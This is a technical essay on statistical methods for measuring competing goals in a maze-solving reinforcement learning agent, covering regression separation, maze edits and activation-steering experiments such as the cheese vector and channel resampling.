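An L1 penalty hides separation because it always gives a finite coefficient. In the example, the coefficient is 2.2 with a penalty of λ = 1, 4.6 with λ = 0.1, and 7.0 with λ = 0.01. The data are the same each time, so the size of the coefficient mostly reflects the researcher's choice of λ. A large coefficient from a penalized fit to a very consistent agent may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly the agent responds to the feature.

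The 1×1 and 2×2 networks are an even more extreme case because they never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. Mini and colleagues left them out of the regressions. With that region excluded, nearly every row would be a miss, and any success would be an accident. It makes more sense to report that the agent always makes the same choice, since a coefficient would add nothing to that result.

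Separation can also be a matter of degree. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test a widely used set of sample-size formulas (*Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*). When the features predicted the outcome very well, the formulas recommended too few cases, and many of the resulting fits had extreme predicted probabilities even though the software reported no failure. Hsieh and colleagues' rule is different but also relies on large-sample approximations, so it is safer to simulate the planned regression with plausible coefficients before relying on either.

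### Firth's correction

The usual remedy for separation is a method that Firth published in 1993 to reduce small-sample bias. It multiplies the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes, by the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. That matrix sums each maze's information about the coefficients, weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability for that maze. As a coefficient grows without limit, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) and the determinant approach zero. The corrected likelihood therefore peaks at a finite value. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) credits Kosmidis and Firth with a proof that it always does.

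For a two-by-two table, the correction amounts to adding half a case to each cell. In the example, the corrected coefficient is

log [(200.5 × 10.5) / (0.5 × 190.5)] ≈ 3.1

If one of the 200 mazes with near cheese had been a miss, the corrected coefficient would be about 2.0, and the odds ratio would fall from about 22 to about 7. The estimate is therefore finite but still very uncertain. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a similar case in a study of intestinal parasites in birds. None of the first 17 seed-eating birds had parasites. After the researchers had examined 30, two did, and the corrected coefficient became much smaller.

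Šinkovec and colleagues also ran simulations to compare Firth's correction with collecting more data until separation disappears. After adjusting for the extra cases, they found the correction more efficient in all but 4 of 72 scenarios. However, its estimates were biased toward zero when samples were small, effects were strong and the outcome was rare.

Their cost adjustment matters less for the maze, where an extra case requires another run of a small network rather than another patient. Researchers studying an agent can usually do both. They should fix the larger number of mazes in advance, because stopping once a miss breaks the separation can bias the estimate.

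### Using the action probabilities

Recording only yes-or-no outcomes hides most of the variation in a very consistent agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent turns toward near cheese with probability 0.99 and toward far cheese with probability 0.95. It takes about 280 runs at each distance to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference from sampled choices. Reading the probabilities from the network shows the difference after one forward pass in each maze.

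For each decision square, researchers can compute the log of the ratio between the probability of the move toward the cheese and that of the move toward the corner. They can then fit an ordinary linear regression to these numbers. The variance of a standardised feature's coefficient is about

s² × VIF / n

where s is the standard deviation of the log-odds that the features leave unexplained. If s were 1, a sample of 550 mazes would give a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.20 for yes-or-no outcomes at a success rate of 71.4 per cent. By the two approximate formulas, the probabilities give the more precise estimate as long as s is below about 2.2. At a success rate of 95 per cent, the threshold is about 4.6.

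This also avoids separation, since an agent that always turns toward the cheese in practice still has different probabilities of doing so in different mazes. But a change from 0.999 to 0.9999 is about as large on the log-odds scale as a change from 0.5 to 0.91, although it hardly affects what the agent does. A few such mazes can dominate the regression, so researchers should check whether the results change without them.

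### Oversampling near-even mazes

Researchers can also collect more mazes where the choice is close to even. At a success rate of 95 per cent, an average maze contributes 0.0475 to the information, and an even maze contributes about five times as much. The risk of bias depends on how the researchers pick the extra mazes.

Researchers could select mazes by distance, using a first regression to predict where the choice will be close. If the regression model is correct, this doesn't bias the coefficients, because the selection depends only on features the regression includes. But if the effect of distance isn't linear, the fitted line will mainly describe the near-even mazes. The sample's success rate and the regression model's accuracy also won't apply to ordinary mazes.

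The researchers could also select mazes by outcome, keeping every miss but only one in 19 successes. If the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, this leaves equal numbers of each. In a correctly specified logistic model, this selection changes only the intercept, which the researchers can correct by adding log 19, or about 2.9. They avoid measuring features in thousands of uninformative mazes, but they don't get more misses.

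The dangerous method is to select mazes by the network's probabilities. Suppose the researchers keep only mazes where the probability of turning toward the cheese is between 0.4 and 0.6. A maze with distant cheese then enters the sample only if something else makes the turn more likely, and a maze with near cheese only if something else makes it less likely. The agent turns toward the cheese about half the time at every distance, so the coefficient for distance is close to zero even if distance has a strong effect. Weighting each maze by the inverse of its chance of selection would correct this, but only if every maze has some chance of entering the sample.

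Near-even mazes can still have highly correlated distances. To reduce the VIF, researchers would have to oversample mazes where the path to the cheese is long but the straight-line distance is short, or where the path is about as short as it can be for that straight-line distance. Selecting on these two distances is as safe as selecting on any other features, but the generator produces few mazes with a long path and a short straight-line distance, so building them may be easier than sampling them.

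## Editing mazes to separate features

Mini and colleagues built a graphical maze editor that makes it easy to draw mazes the generator rarely produces.

Editing a maze means changing a few walls or moving the cheese and leaving the rest alone, so maze size, the approach to the fork and even features nobody thought to measure can stay the same. A regression instead compares different mazes and adjusts statistically for their other differences. This works only for the features included in the model, and only if their effects have the form the model assumes.

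The effect of an edit is the change in first-move probability at the decision square. Two forward passes, one before the edit and one after, give the exact effect in that maze. If the probability of turning toward the cheese falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the edit caused the whole drop. We still don't know which aspect of the edit was responsible, or whether the effect would be the same in other mazes.

Wall edits usually come in pairs because the mazes have no loops. Blocking a corridor cuts off everything beyond it, and opening a wall between two corridors creates a loop, which gives the mouse a second route and possibly a second decision point. To lengthen the path to the cheese, a researcher can block the corridor just before the cheese and open the cheese's square to a more distant part of the same branch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose mazes consist of randomly scattered wall blocks, note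 that adding or removing a wall can change whether the mouse can reach the cheese. They use a shortest-path algorithm to compute the best possible return in a level, and the same calculation would show whether an edited maze has the intended distances.

### The published examples

Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes that differ in the length of the path from the fork to the cheese. According to the caption, the straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese and to the corner are the same in both mazes. The mouse is far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path is longer. Peli Grietzer, in an account of the statistics, describes this result as reliable across the team's edits.

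This is better evidence for an effect of path length than the regression coefficient is. Visual closeness can't explain the drop because the straight-line distance didn't change, and lapses along the route can't explain it if the drop already appears at the first move. However, the published figure shows only an arrow in each square, not the probabilities themselves. The arrow's horizontal component is P(right) − P(left) and its vertical component is P(up) − P(down), so different policies can produce the same arrow. For example, a mouse that always stays put and one that goes up or down with equal probability both get an arrow of zero length.

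Two mazes from the March 2023 report illustrate the influence of the cheese's distance from the corner. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but refuses a two-square detour in the other. The cheese it takes is near the corner, while the cheese it refuses is far from the corner but closer to the fork, both along the path and in a straight line. The distances from the fork to the cheese therefore can't explain the difference.

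A corner whose pull fades with distance doesn't explain this either. The fork is within a few squares of the cheese in both mazes, so when the cheese is far from the corner, the fork almost certainly is too. The two-attraction model would then predict that the mouse shows more interest in the cheese, but it shows less. This supports the idea that the cheese's position changes the strength of its pull. But the report doesn't present either maze as an edit of the other, so they may also differ in size and layout.

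The team had more trouble isolating the Euclidean distance from the fork to the cheese. Peli Grietzer calls their experience with such edits "mixed and limited" and says the results were often suggestive but hard to interpret. These mazes are harder to make because moving the cheese closer in a straight line also tends to shorten its path and change its distance from the corner. The researcher has to reroute the branch to restore the path length and place the cheese where its distance from the corner stays the same.

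The team selected all these examples as illustrations, and none comes from a measured sample. It describes its experience with the path and corner edits as extensive but non-rigorous, and doesn't report how many edits it tried, how many worked or how large the average change was. A single maze can easily be atypical. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around one wall layout, they found that some of their agents had "blind spots", cheese positions where the agents did badly although they coped with others.

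### A two-by-two test

A proper test would pair both short and long paths from the fork to the cheese with both small and large straight-line distances. The following design also holds the cheese's distance from the corner fixed.

This example uses a full 25×25 maze with squares numbered by column and row, from (1, 1) at the bottom left to (25, 25) at the top right. The fork is at (5, 13). The mouse arrives from the left, and the route to the corner goes up from the fork and then along the top edge. The cheese is at either (9, 13) or (13, 9). These positions are mirror images across the diagonal from the start to the corner, so both are exactly 20 squares from the corner and have the same coordinate norm.

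| Path | Straight line | Cheese | Branch from the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 4 squares | (9, 13) | 4 down, 4 right, 4 up |
| 12 steps | 8.9 squares | (13, 9) | 2 down, 8 right, 2 down |
| 24 steps | 4 squares | (9, 13) | 10 down, 4 right, 10 up |
| 24 steps | 8.9 squares | (13, 9) | 10 down, 8 right, 6 up |

Every branch begins with a step down and has two turns. Unlike in the randomly generated mazes, the two distances are uncorrelated, so neither inflates the variance of the other's estimated effect.

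These four mazes form one layout. The researchers would make many more, with the fork and cheese in different places and different side passages filling the rest of the maze. They would then average the first-move probability in each cell. With invented averages, the result might be:

| | Near cheese | Far cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Long path | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Lengthening the path lowers the probability by 0.40 when the cheese is near and by 0.50 when it is far. The main effect of path length is the average of these changes, −0.45. Moving the cheese farther away lowers the probability by 0.15 on the short path and 0.25 on the long one, so the main effect of distance is −0.20. The interaction is the difference between those last two changes, −0.25 − (−0.15) = −0.10, which means that in these invented results, straight-line distance matters more when the path is long.

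That conclusion depends on the scale. The odds of turning toward the cheese are 9 and 3 in the top row, and 1 and 1/3 in the bottom row. Moving the cheese farther away divides the odds by three on either path, so the interaction in log-odds is zero, and a logistic regression without an interaction term fits all four numbers exactly. Researchers who want to check the regression's assumptions should compute the log-odds in each maze and then average them.

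The effect of straight-line distance is the theoretically interesting one, because an agent that only maximized discounted reward would produce nearly the same values in both columns of the table.

The sample size is the number of layouts, because the four mazes in a layout share most of their squares. Suppose that, after subtracting each layout's average level, the probabilities within a cell vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 layouts, each main effect has a standard error of 0.02. The interaction has a standard error of 0.04, because it is a difference between two differences. It would take 400 layouts to estimate the interaction as precisely as a main effect.

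### Testing the pull of a distant corner

Edits could also help settle whether a distant corner attracts the mouse less, which the regressions left open. The researcher would add a detour between the fork and the corner without changing the fork, the cheese, the branch leading to the cheese, or the path from the start to the fork. The two-attraction model predicts that the mouse will then turn toward the cheese more often.

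The rival explanations for the positive coefficient don't predict this, because maze size stays the same, the mouse has no fewer steps in which to go astray before the fork, and the cheese's distance from the corner doesn't change. The test seems worth running, since the team's published accounts discuss edits only for the three distances in its final model. But it would cover only path distance to the corner. The March model used a Euclidean distance, and changing that means moving the fork, which alters several other distances unless the researcher also moves the cheese and reroutes the corridors.

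### Matched mazes from a large pool

Searching a large pool of generated mazes for suitable ones is faster than drawing hundreds by hand. A program can compute the distances in each maze from its walls, without running the network.

For the two-by-two test, the program would look for mazes with a path of about 12 or 24 steps and a straight-line distance of about 4 or 9 squares. It would group them into sets of four, with one maze for each combination. The mazes in a set would have the same size, the same direction for the first step toward the cheese and, to within a square, the same distance from the cheese to the corner. The researchers would then run the network once at each fork. They should fix the matching rules before they see any of the network's probabilities, so that they can't favour sets that give the expected answer.

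Matching doesn't assume that the effect of distance is linear, and it uses only mazes that the generator produces. But it equalises only the properties the researchers list. The four mazes in a set have different walls throughout, so anything else that tends to accompany a long path could still cause the difference. Because the distances are strongly correlated, two of the four combinations will also be rare, which limits the number of complete sets. A compromise is to search for mazes that are nearly right and then edit a few squares.

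### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used matched grids to look for a second goal in a language model. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, read a text version of the whole grid and was told to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Each test grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. A control grid was identical but had no key.

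Across 100 pairs of grids, the agent picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Because the routes are equally short, taking the key does not lengthen the agent's path, so even a weak attraction can affect the choice. In other grids, where the researchers had removed the door that the key would open, the agent took the key in only 17 per cent of runs, but 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

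The figure of 67.3 per cent is well beyond chance if the agent would otherwise have split evenly between the routes, but it might have preferred that route anyway. Counting how often the agent crossed the square where the key would have been in the control grids could settle this, but the published results don't include that count. The key's effect on success is also uncertain. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference of about four runs.

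### Unintended effects of an edit

Some combinations of straight-line distance and path length are impossible. Because the mouse can't move diagonally, a path is at least as long as the horizontal and vertical separations added together. In the two-by-two design, the far cheese is 8 columns and 4 rows from the fork, so the path to it takes at least 12 steps. The design therefore can't test cheese that is only a few steps away, where the mouse may behave differently. If the fork and the cheese stay in place, edits can change the path's length only by an even number of steps.

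Researchers also cannot vary all three path distances independently, because the distance from the cheese to the corner is the sum of the other two. Adding 12 steps to the cheese's branch also adds 12 steps between the cheese and the corner.

An edit can also change the direction of the first step. The mouse tends to travel up and to the right, so a branch that starts downward may get a lower probability than one that starts to the right, whatever its length. Researchers can keep the first step the same within a layout, and they can also transpose the maze by swapping its rows and columns. Transposing preserves the start, the top-right corner and every distance, but turns a first step down into a first step left. Arghal and colleagues transposed, reflected and rotated their grids and found no significant change in their agent's performance over 300 pairs. Most reflections and rotations would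 not suit the mouse because they would move its start from the bottom left.

A longer branch may have more junctions, so researchers should count the junctions and keep the number equal where they can. They should also leave the walls near the top-right corner unchanged, because an edit there can change the mouse's choice without affecting the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that opening a path to the extreme top-right square strengthens the mouse's attraction to the corner.

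Finally, an edited maze may be unlike any in training. The generator fills its mazes with branching passages, and the network could behave erratically in a maze with one long corridor surrounded by solid wall. One sign would be a higher probability of doing nothing or turning back, so researchers should record the probabilities of all five actions. They can also make sham edits, which change a similar number of wall squares in similar places but leave all the measured distances the same. If sham edits shift the first-move probability by nearly as much as edits that lengthen the path, they can't attribute the shift to path length.

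## Editing activations and measuring the choice

An activation edit changes the network's internal numbers rather than the picture of the maze, so it can show where in the network information about the cheese affects the choice. The change in first-move probabilities at the decision square can measure the effect of both activation edits and maze edits.

Mini and colleagues edited activations at one layer about halfway through the network. The layer outputs 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out roughly like the maze picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. The later layers get all their information about the maze from these activations, so replacing them all with the values from another maze would make the network choose its action exactly as if it had been given that other maze.

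### The cheese vector

To compute the cheese vector, the team runs the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse on the starting square both times. The vector is the first set of activations minus the second. If a layer had only two activations, with values of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The team then applies the same vector at every step of the run:

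edited activations = activations + α × cheese vector

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it.

On the starting square, subtraction gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. On other squares it may not, because the mouse has moved from where it was when the team computed the vector. But each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. When the cheese is far from both the starting square and the mouse, no activation depends on both the cheese and the mouse, so subtraction still gives exactly the no-cheese activations. The match can fail only when the cheese is fairly near one of them, which is often true at the decision square, where the team measures the choice.

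Mini and colleagues tested the vector at decision squares in 100 mazes. Subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese. In their March 2023 report, they used seeds 0 to 99 and found a few tiny increases, which they attributed to noise. If the paper used the same seeds, the number of decision squares may be closer to 50 than 100, because only about half the mazes in the main sample passed the filters.

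Any large enough disturbance might stop the mouse from finding the cheese, so the team also added random numbers of about the same size as the entries in the cheese vector. The random numbers made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse able to navigate, and it usually headed for the top right instead of the cheese.

In several mazes, the edited network behaved just as the unedited network did with the cheese removed from the picture, but in a few others it behaved differently. The vector also works in a different maze if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, but usually not otherwise. It therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place in the picture, largely regardless of how the walls are arranged.

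Turner also tried the technique on the networks other than the 5×5 one and found that it worked on all those that go out of their way for cheese, although the 2×2 network rarely does so and was hard to judge. After the edit, the 14×14 network weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it, perhaps because a full subtraction was too strong.

One reader of the March report pointed out that subtracting the cheese at the input layer would erase it from the image. He expected the subtraction to keep working at later layers while the network was still decoding the image, and to fail once the network had begun planning its moves. Repeating the decision-square measurement at each layer would test this.

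Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect on the probability of the move toward the cheese. Mini and colleagues found no appreciable difference with other values of α.

### The top-right vector

An open path to the extreme top-right square makes the mouse more likely to head for that corner, so Turner used such a path to compute a second vector. He edited a maze's walls so that its reachable top-right square was higher up, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Both mazes had the mouse on the starting square and the cheese in the same place.

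The paper's formula for this vector differs from Turner's description and is probably a misprint. It subtracts the edited maze from the original and leaves the cheese out of the edited one. Adding that vector would make the path to the corner look less open and also add the cheese vector. The paper's appendix agrees with Turner.

Adding the top-right vector at decision squares in 100 mazes raised the probability of the move toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't lower that probability, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

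In one maze, he also varied the strength of the edit. Half the vector had a minor effect, and the full vector had a strong one. Multiplying the vector by five or ten added little to that effect, but multiplying it by twenty made the mouse much more likely to go down or left, away from the corner. The edit usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one of them it had none. A vector from one maze often worked in another, but vectors from small mazes sometimes made the mouse take strange routes through large ones.

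Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which Turner describes as roughly additive. We'd expect this if the cheese and the corner attract the mouse separately. A stricter test would check whether the two effects add in log-odds at the decision square, as the two-attraction model predicts.

### Why the effects are one-sided

This may be because the team computes each vector as the difference between two real mazes, and the ordinary test maze already matches one of them.

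| Edit | State of the test maze | Direction of the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract cheese vector | Cheese present | Toward "no cheese" | Large |
| Add cheese vector | Cheese present | Beyond "cheese present" | Almost none |
| Add top-right vector | Path closed | Toward "path open" | Large |
| Subtract top-right vector | Path closed | Beyond "path closed" | None |

The two effective edits push the activations toward values that the network produces for a real maze, while the two ineffective ones push them the other way, past the values for the maze the mouse is already in. Peli Grietzer similarly proposed, for the cheese vector, that strengthening the cheese signal may change nothing if the network already registers the cheese clearly.

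Researchers could test the explanation by adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese, which should attract the mouse to the empty square. They could also subtract the top-right vector in a maze with an open path to the corner, which should weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner.

Some evidence suggests that adding cheese information can steer the mouse when no cheese is present. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and set a single activation in channel 55, which tracks the cheese's position, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. In 13×13 mazes, its average path score (the per-step probability of following the route to the chosen square) was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the layer probably carry cheese information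 too.

These one-sided effects also limit what we can learn from the cheese vector about the mouse's preferences. Suppose one agent turns toward the cheese with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.6, and both would do so with probability 0.1 if the cheese weren't there. Subtracting the cheese vector would lower both probabilities to 0.1. The first agent's would fall further only because it started higher, which the researchers would already know before the edit. Adding the vector wouldn't raise the second agent's probability, even though it is well below 1.

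So the edit can remove information about the cheese without measuring how much the agent values it. Measuring that would require an edit that changes how strongly the cheese attracts the agent but leaves the information about its position intact.

### Swapping the cheese-tracking channels

Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels and picked the eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese. This doesn't show that the channels carry only the cheese's position, or that the later layers use it. To test both, the team replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from a second maze, the donor, and left the other 117 channels unchanged.

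If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a donor with cheese in the same place shouldn't affect the choice, even if its walls are different. A donor with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if its own cheese had moved. In tests on 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the donor's cheese was elsewhere and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

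The gap of 29 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. The 11 per cent shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, or that mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network somewhat.

The 60 per cent of cases with no change aren't necessarily failures. The path to the donor's cheese position may start with the same move as the path to the real cheese, or the mouse may have been heading for the top-right corner anyway. The team's examples suggest the second explanation is common, because when the donor's cheese position was far from that corner, the mouse usually ignored it and went to the corner.

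Counting how often the most probable action changes has the same weakness as accuracy, since it misses even a drop in that action's probability from 0.99 to 0.55. The count also doesn't show whether the new action leads toward the donor's cheese position. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a stricter standard: editing a representation should change the policy as if the world had changed. Reporting how often the new action was right for the donor's cheese position would meet that standard.

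### Averages over the whole maze

The evidence is weaker when averaged over every open square. In the first 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on each open square and measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities. As a control, they repeated this with eleven randomly chosen channels.

| Channels | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
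| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the team predicted, the cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But with the cheese in the same place, resampling these channels still changed behaviour more than resampling the random ones did. If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position, this change should have been close to zero. The team had expected clearer results, and suggested that they had probably picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's actions, which would increase the change in behaviour whether the cheese was in the same place or a different one.

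Averaging over squares also dilutes any effect at the decision square. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares. If an edit moved half of the probability from the cheese move to the corner move at the decision square and changed nothing elsewhere, the average change would be only 0.15 per cent. Small changes in dead ends that the mouse never visits could easily outweigh it.

The decision square alone is the most direct place to measure the choice between the two goals. For a measurement across several squares, each square could be weighted by its expected number of visits during a run from the start. This would be better than weighting squares by how much time the mouse spends there in the long run, which a reader of the March report suggested. A mouse that reaches its destination tends to stay there, so long-run weighting would give most of the weight to the last square.

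### A channel that signals a direction

A follow-up study of the same network, published in July 2023, looked at the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines its channels to choose an action. The study compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first step toward the cheese from up to right. Channel 121 was among those that responded strongly. Its activations added up to 36.7 when the path to the cheese led up and to much less when it led in another direction.

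The author then put the mouse on decision squares in 25×25 mazes and kept only cases where channel 121's total exceeded 30. In 1,000 cases with the cheese in the training region, the path to it almost always led up, and the mouse almost always went up. In another 1,000 cases with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

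Channel 73 does much the same for moves to the right. When its total was above 30 and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of cases. The cheese lay to the right in 33 per cent of cases, and the corner did in the rest. So these channels seem to signal which way to go, and outside the training conditions they often point to the corner. Channel 121 pointed to the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the corner, which fits the negative coefficient on that distance in the three-feature model.

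Keeping only cases with a high channel total selects them by the network's own activity, so the percentages don't describe ordinary decision squares. The author also notes that the forks were probably closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese was in the training region, and that the comparison didn't control for this.

With the channel set to zero as a direct test of its influence, the mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of 1,000 mazes, compared with 40 per cent without the edit. The mazes were 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so going up was usually a mistake. The edited network succeeded where the original failed in 15.7 per cent of mazes, and the original succeeded where the edited one failed in 3.5 per cent. Random action sampling would produce some differences in both directions, but not such an uneven split.

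The experiment shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse up, but not that the channel serves the corner goal, because the same edit should make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese in mazes where the cheese lies above the fork. Measuring the first-move probability at forks with the cheese above and the corner to the right would show whether the channel promotes moving up or going to the corner. Zeroing 16 important channels at once changed the mouse's behaviour a great deal in one maze, but the mouse still went to the cheese, which means that many channels must help steer it there.

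### An agent with several keys

A recent master's thesis applies similar methods to an agent with more than two targets in Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network is smaller than the mouse's, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15.

The test maze was cross-shaped and had no locks, and each arm held one of the four objects, placed at random. The agent could walk straight to any of them, so its first pickup measured its preference. It took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

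The author then added the same number to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers. With an offset of +4.8, the agent took the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Negative offsets favoured the red key, but the agent took it first in at most 52 per cent of runs, at an offset of −5.8. The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing at extreme offsets.

The thesis suggests that the agent switches to green because raising every activation makes the layer look as it would later in the game, after the blue key is gone. In normal play, parts of this layer are strongly negative around objects the agent has not yet collected, and they rise toward zero as it collects them. The average in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode.

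The explanation doesn't account for the red key. The agent collects red last, so red should take over at larger positive offsets, but in this layer it takes over at negative ones. In an earlier layer, red takes over at positive offsets, and an offset of only +0.30 made the agent take the red key first 75 per cent of the time. The author is unsure why negative offsets lead to red.

Setting the activations to zero in the areas covering three of the four arms gave clearer results. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, and it still avoided the zeroed arms when the objects swapped places. The edit therefore changes which places the agent treats as worth visiting, and provides little evidence about its preference for one key over another.

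### Activations outside the normal range

According to the thesis, the offsets push the network into states that it doesn't reach in normal play. In a related experiment, which changed one channel at a single location, most of the successful edits needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such an edit can reliably redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one that normally picks its target. Setting activations to zero keeps them within the normal range, so it provides better evidence of how the agent ordinarily chooses.

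The same concern applies to the mouse. Mini and colleagues tuned the value of +5.5 for channel 55 by hand on one maze to get a strong effect. Subtracting the cheese vector is safer because it produces activations close to those for a real maze without cheese. Multiplying the top-right vector by 20 clearly went too far.

Even a small edit can give a model activations it wouldn't normally have. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026) examines how the language model Llama-3.1 8B represents the days of the week. The activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle. Moving them along the circle from Monday to Friday shifted the model's answer through the days in between. Moving them in a straight line across the circle produced some answers that weren't days.

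Subtracting half the cheese vector moves the activations halfway along a straight line from "cheese" to "no cheese". Both ends are close to natural states, but the midpoint may not be, so subtracting half the vector doesn't necessarily make the mouse half as interested in cheese.

Researchers can check for this by recording the normal range of every activation over a few thousand mazes and reporting how many edited values fall outside it. They should also check that the mouse still moves sensibly in corridors, where both goals require the same action. The range check can miss combinations of activations that never occur in normal operation, even though each activation is within its own range.

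### Adding edits to the choice model

Researchers can combine the regression and the activation edits in one model. They would run the network twice at each decision square, once normally and once with the edit, and use the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the cheese move and the corner move as the outcome:

log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e × (d + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)

The x's are distances, and e is 1 with the edit and 0 without it. The b's are the coefficients without the edit, d is the edit's effect on the overall level, and each c is the edit's effect on one coefficient. With the edit, the coefficient on x₁ is b₁ + c₁.

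If subtracting the cheese vector removes cheese-seeking, the coefficients on the distances to the cheese should shrink toward zero. In the three-feature model, the coefficient on path distance is −0.577. Assuming the same coefficient for first moves, c would be +0.577 if path distance completely lost its influence. The coefficient on the distance from the fork to the corner, which the three-feature model leaves out, should stay about the same.

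The average drop in the cheese probability can't show this. In an invented example, the mouse turns toward near cheese with log-odds of 3 and toward far cheese with log-odds of 0.

| | Near cheese | Far cheese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Edit lowers log-odds by 4 everywhere | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Edit removes cheese information | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both edits lower the average by about 0.6. After the uniform drop, the mouse still responds to distance as strongly as before, with log-odds of −1 for near cheese and −4 for far cheese, but after the edit that removes cheese information, distance has no effect. In the joint model, the uniform drop would appear as a large d with c's of zero, and the loss of information as c's that cancel the b's.

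Zero may not be quite the right benchmark, because the cheese's position is also related to the maze's layout. A branch that holds cheese near the corner tends to lead up and to the right, and a mouse seeking the corner may enter it even if it can't see the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner would then still predict the first move. Researchers should run a third condition with the cheese erased from the picture. If the cheese vector only hides the cheese, the coefficients in the edited and erased conditions should match, except perhaps at forks close to the cheese.

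General damage to the network can also shrink coefficients. If an edit halved all the action logits, the choices would be more random and every coefficient would fall by roughly half. A loss of cheese-seeking should change the coefficients on the cheese distances but leave the coefficient on the corner distance unchanged. Random noise of the same size as the cheese vector would be a useful comparison here too.

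The model is easy to fit because both runs use the same maze. Subtracting the unedited log-odds from the edited log-odds leaves

change = d + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

so researchers can regress the change on the distances directly. Anything about the maze that affects both runs equally, such as its size, cancels out. If the unexplained part of the change has a standard deviation of 1, and the VIF is again about 4.65, then 100 mazes give a standard error of about 0.22 for the change in a standardised coefficient. That would be barely enough to detect a change of 0.577, whereas 1,000 mazes would give a standard error of about 0.07. Recording only whether the mouse reaches the cheese would work badly, because it rarely does so after the edit and the data could be separated.

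The same approach would make the resampling test more precise. The regression could include distances both to the real cheese and to where the cheese was in the donor. If the later layers use the donor's position as the cheese's position, the coefficients on the real distances should fall toward zero and those on the donor distances should take their place.

Mini and colleagues fitted their regressions and measured their activation edits separately. No published study appears to have combined the two in a joint model, for this network or a similar agent. Their code and maze seeds are public, and the analysis would take little compute because the network needs only a few forward passes per maze.

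### Agents with a learned world model

All the agents so far choose actions directly from an image. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the world model's internal state, and a third, the critic, estimates future reward.

In a 2023 forum discussion of the mouse's statistics, a commenter proposed training DreamerV3 on the same cheese task. Turner replied that he would be somewhat surprised if it got the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. The commenter then offered to bet at even odds that it would, and put the chance of it succeeding in more than 99 per cent at one in five. Both thought something like the cheese vector would probably still work, but the commenter expected most of the behavioural statistics not to carry over.

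Nobody seems to have published this experiment, or any comparable study of competing goals at decision points in an agent with a learned world model. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* comes closest. It identifies small subnetworks that store and use the agent's memory, some with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters, and edits the agent's behaviour through them with an average success rate of 90 per cent. But it doesn't test which of two conflicting goals the agent follows.

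Other recent work edits world models and measures their predictions, not an agent's choice between goals. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) changes a model's 192-number internal state once and lets the model predict the next 12 steps unaided. The edit succeeds if the predictions match a simulator's results for the altered situation. *Compact but Moving* (2026) describes recent interventions on world models as concerned with physical and environmental variables.

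Researchers repeating the maze experiment with DreamerV3 would have to account for memory because DreamerV3, unlike the mouse's network, has an internal state that depends on what it saw earlier. They would need to bring the agent to each fork by the same route with and without the edit. They would also need to decide whether to apply the edit once or at every step, since the effects of a single edit can persist.

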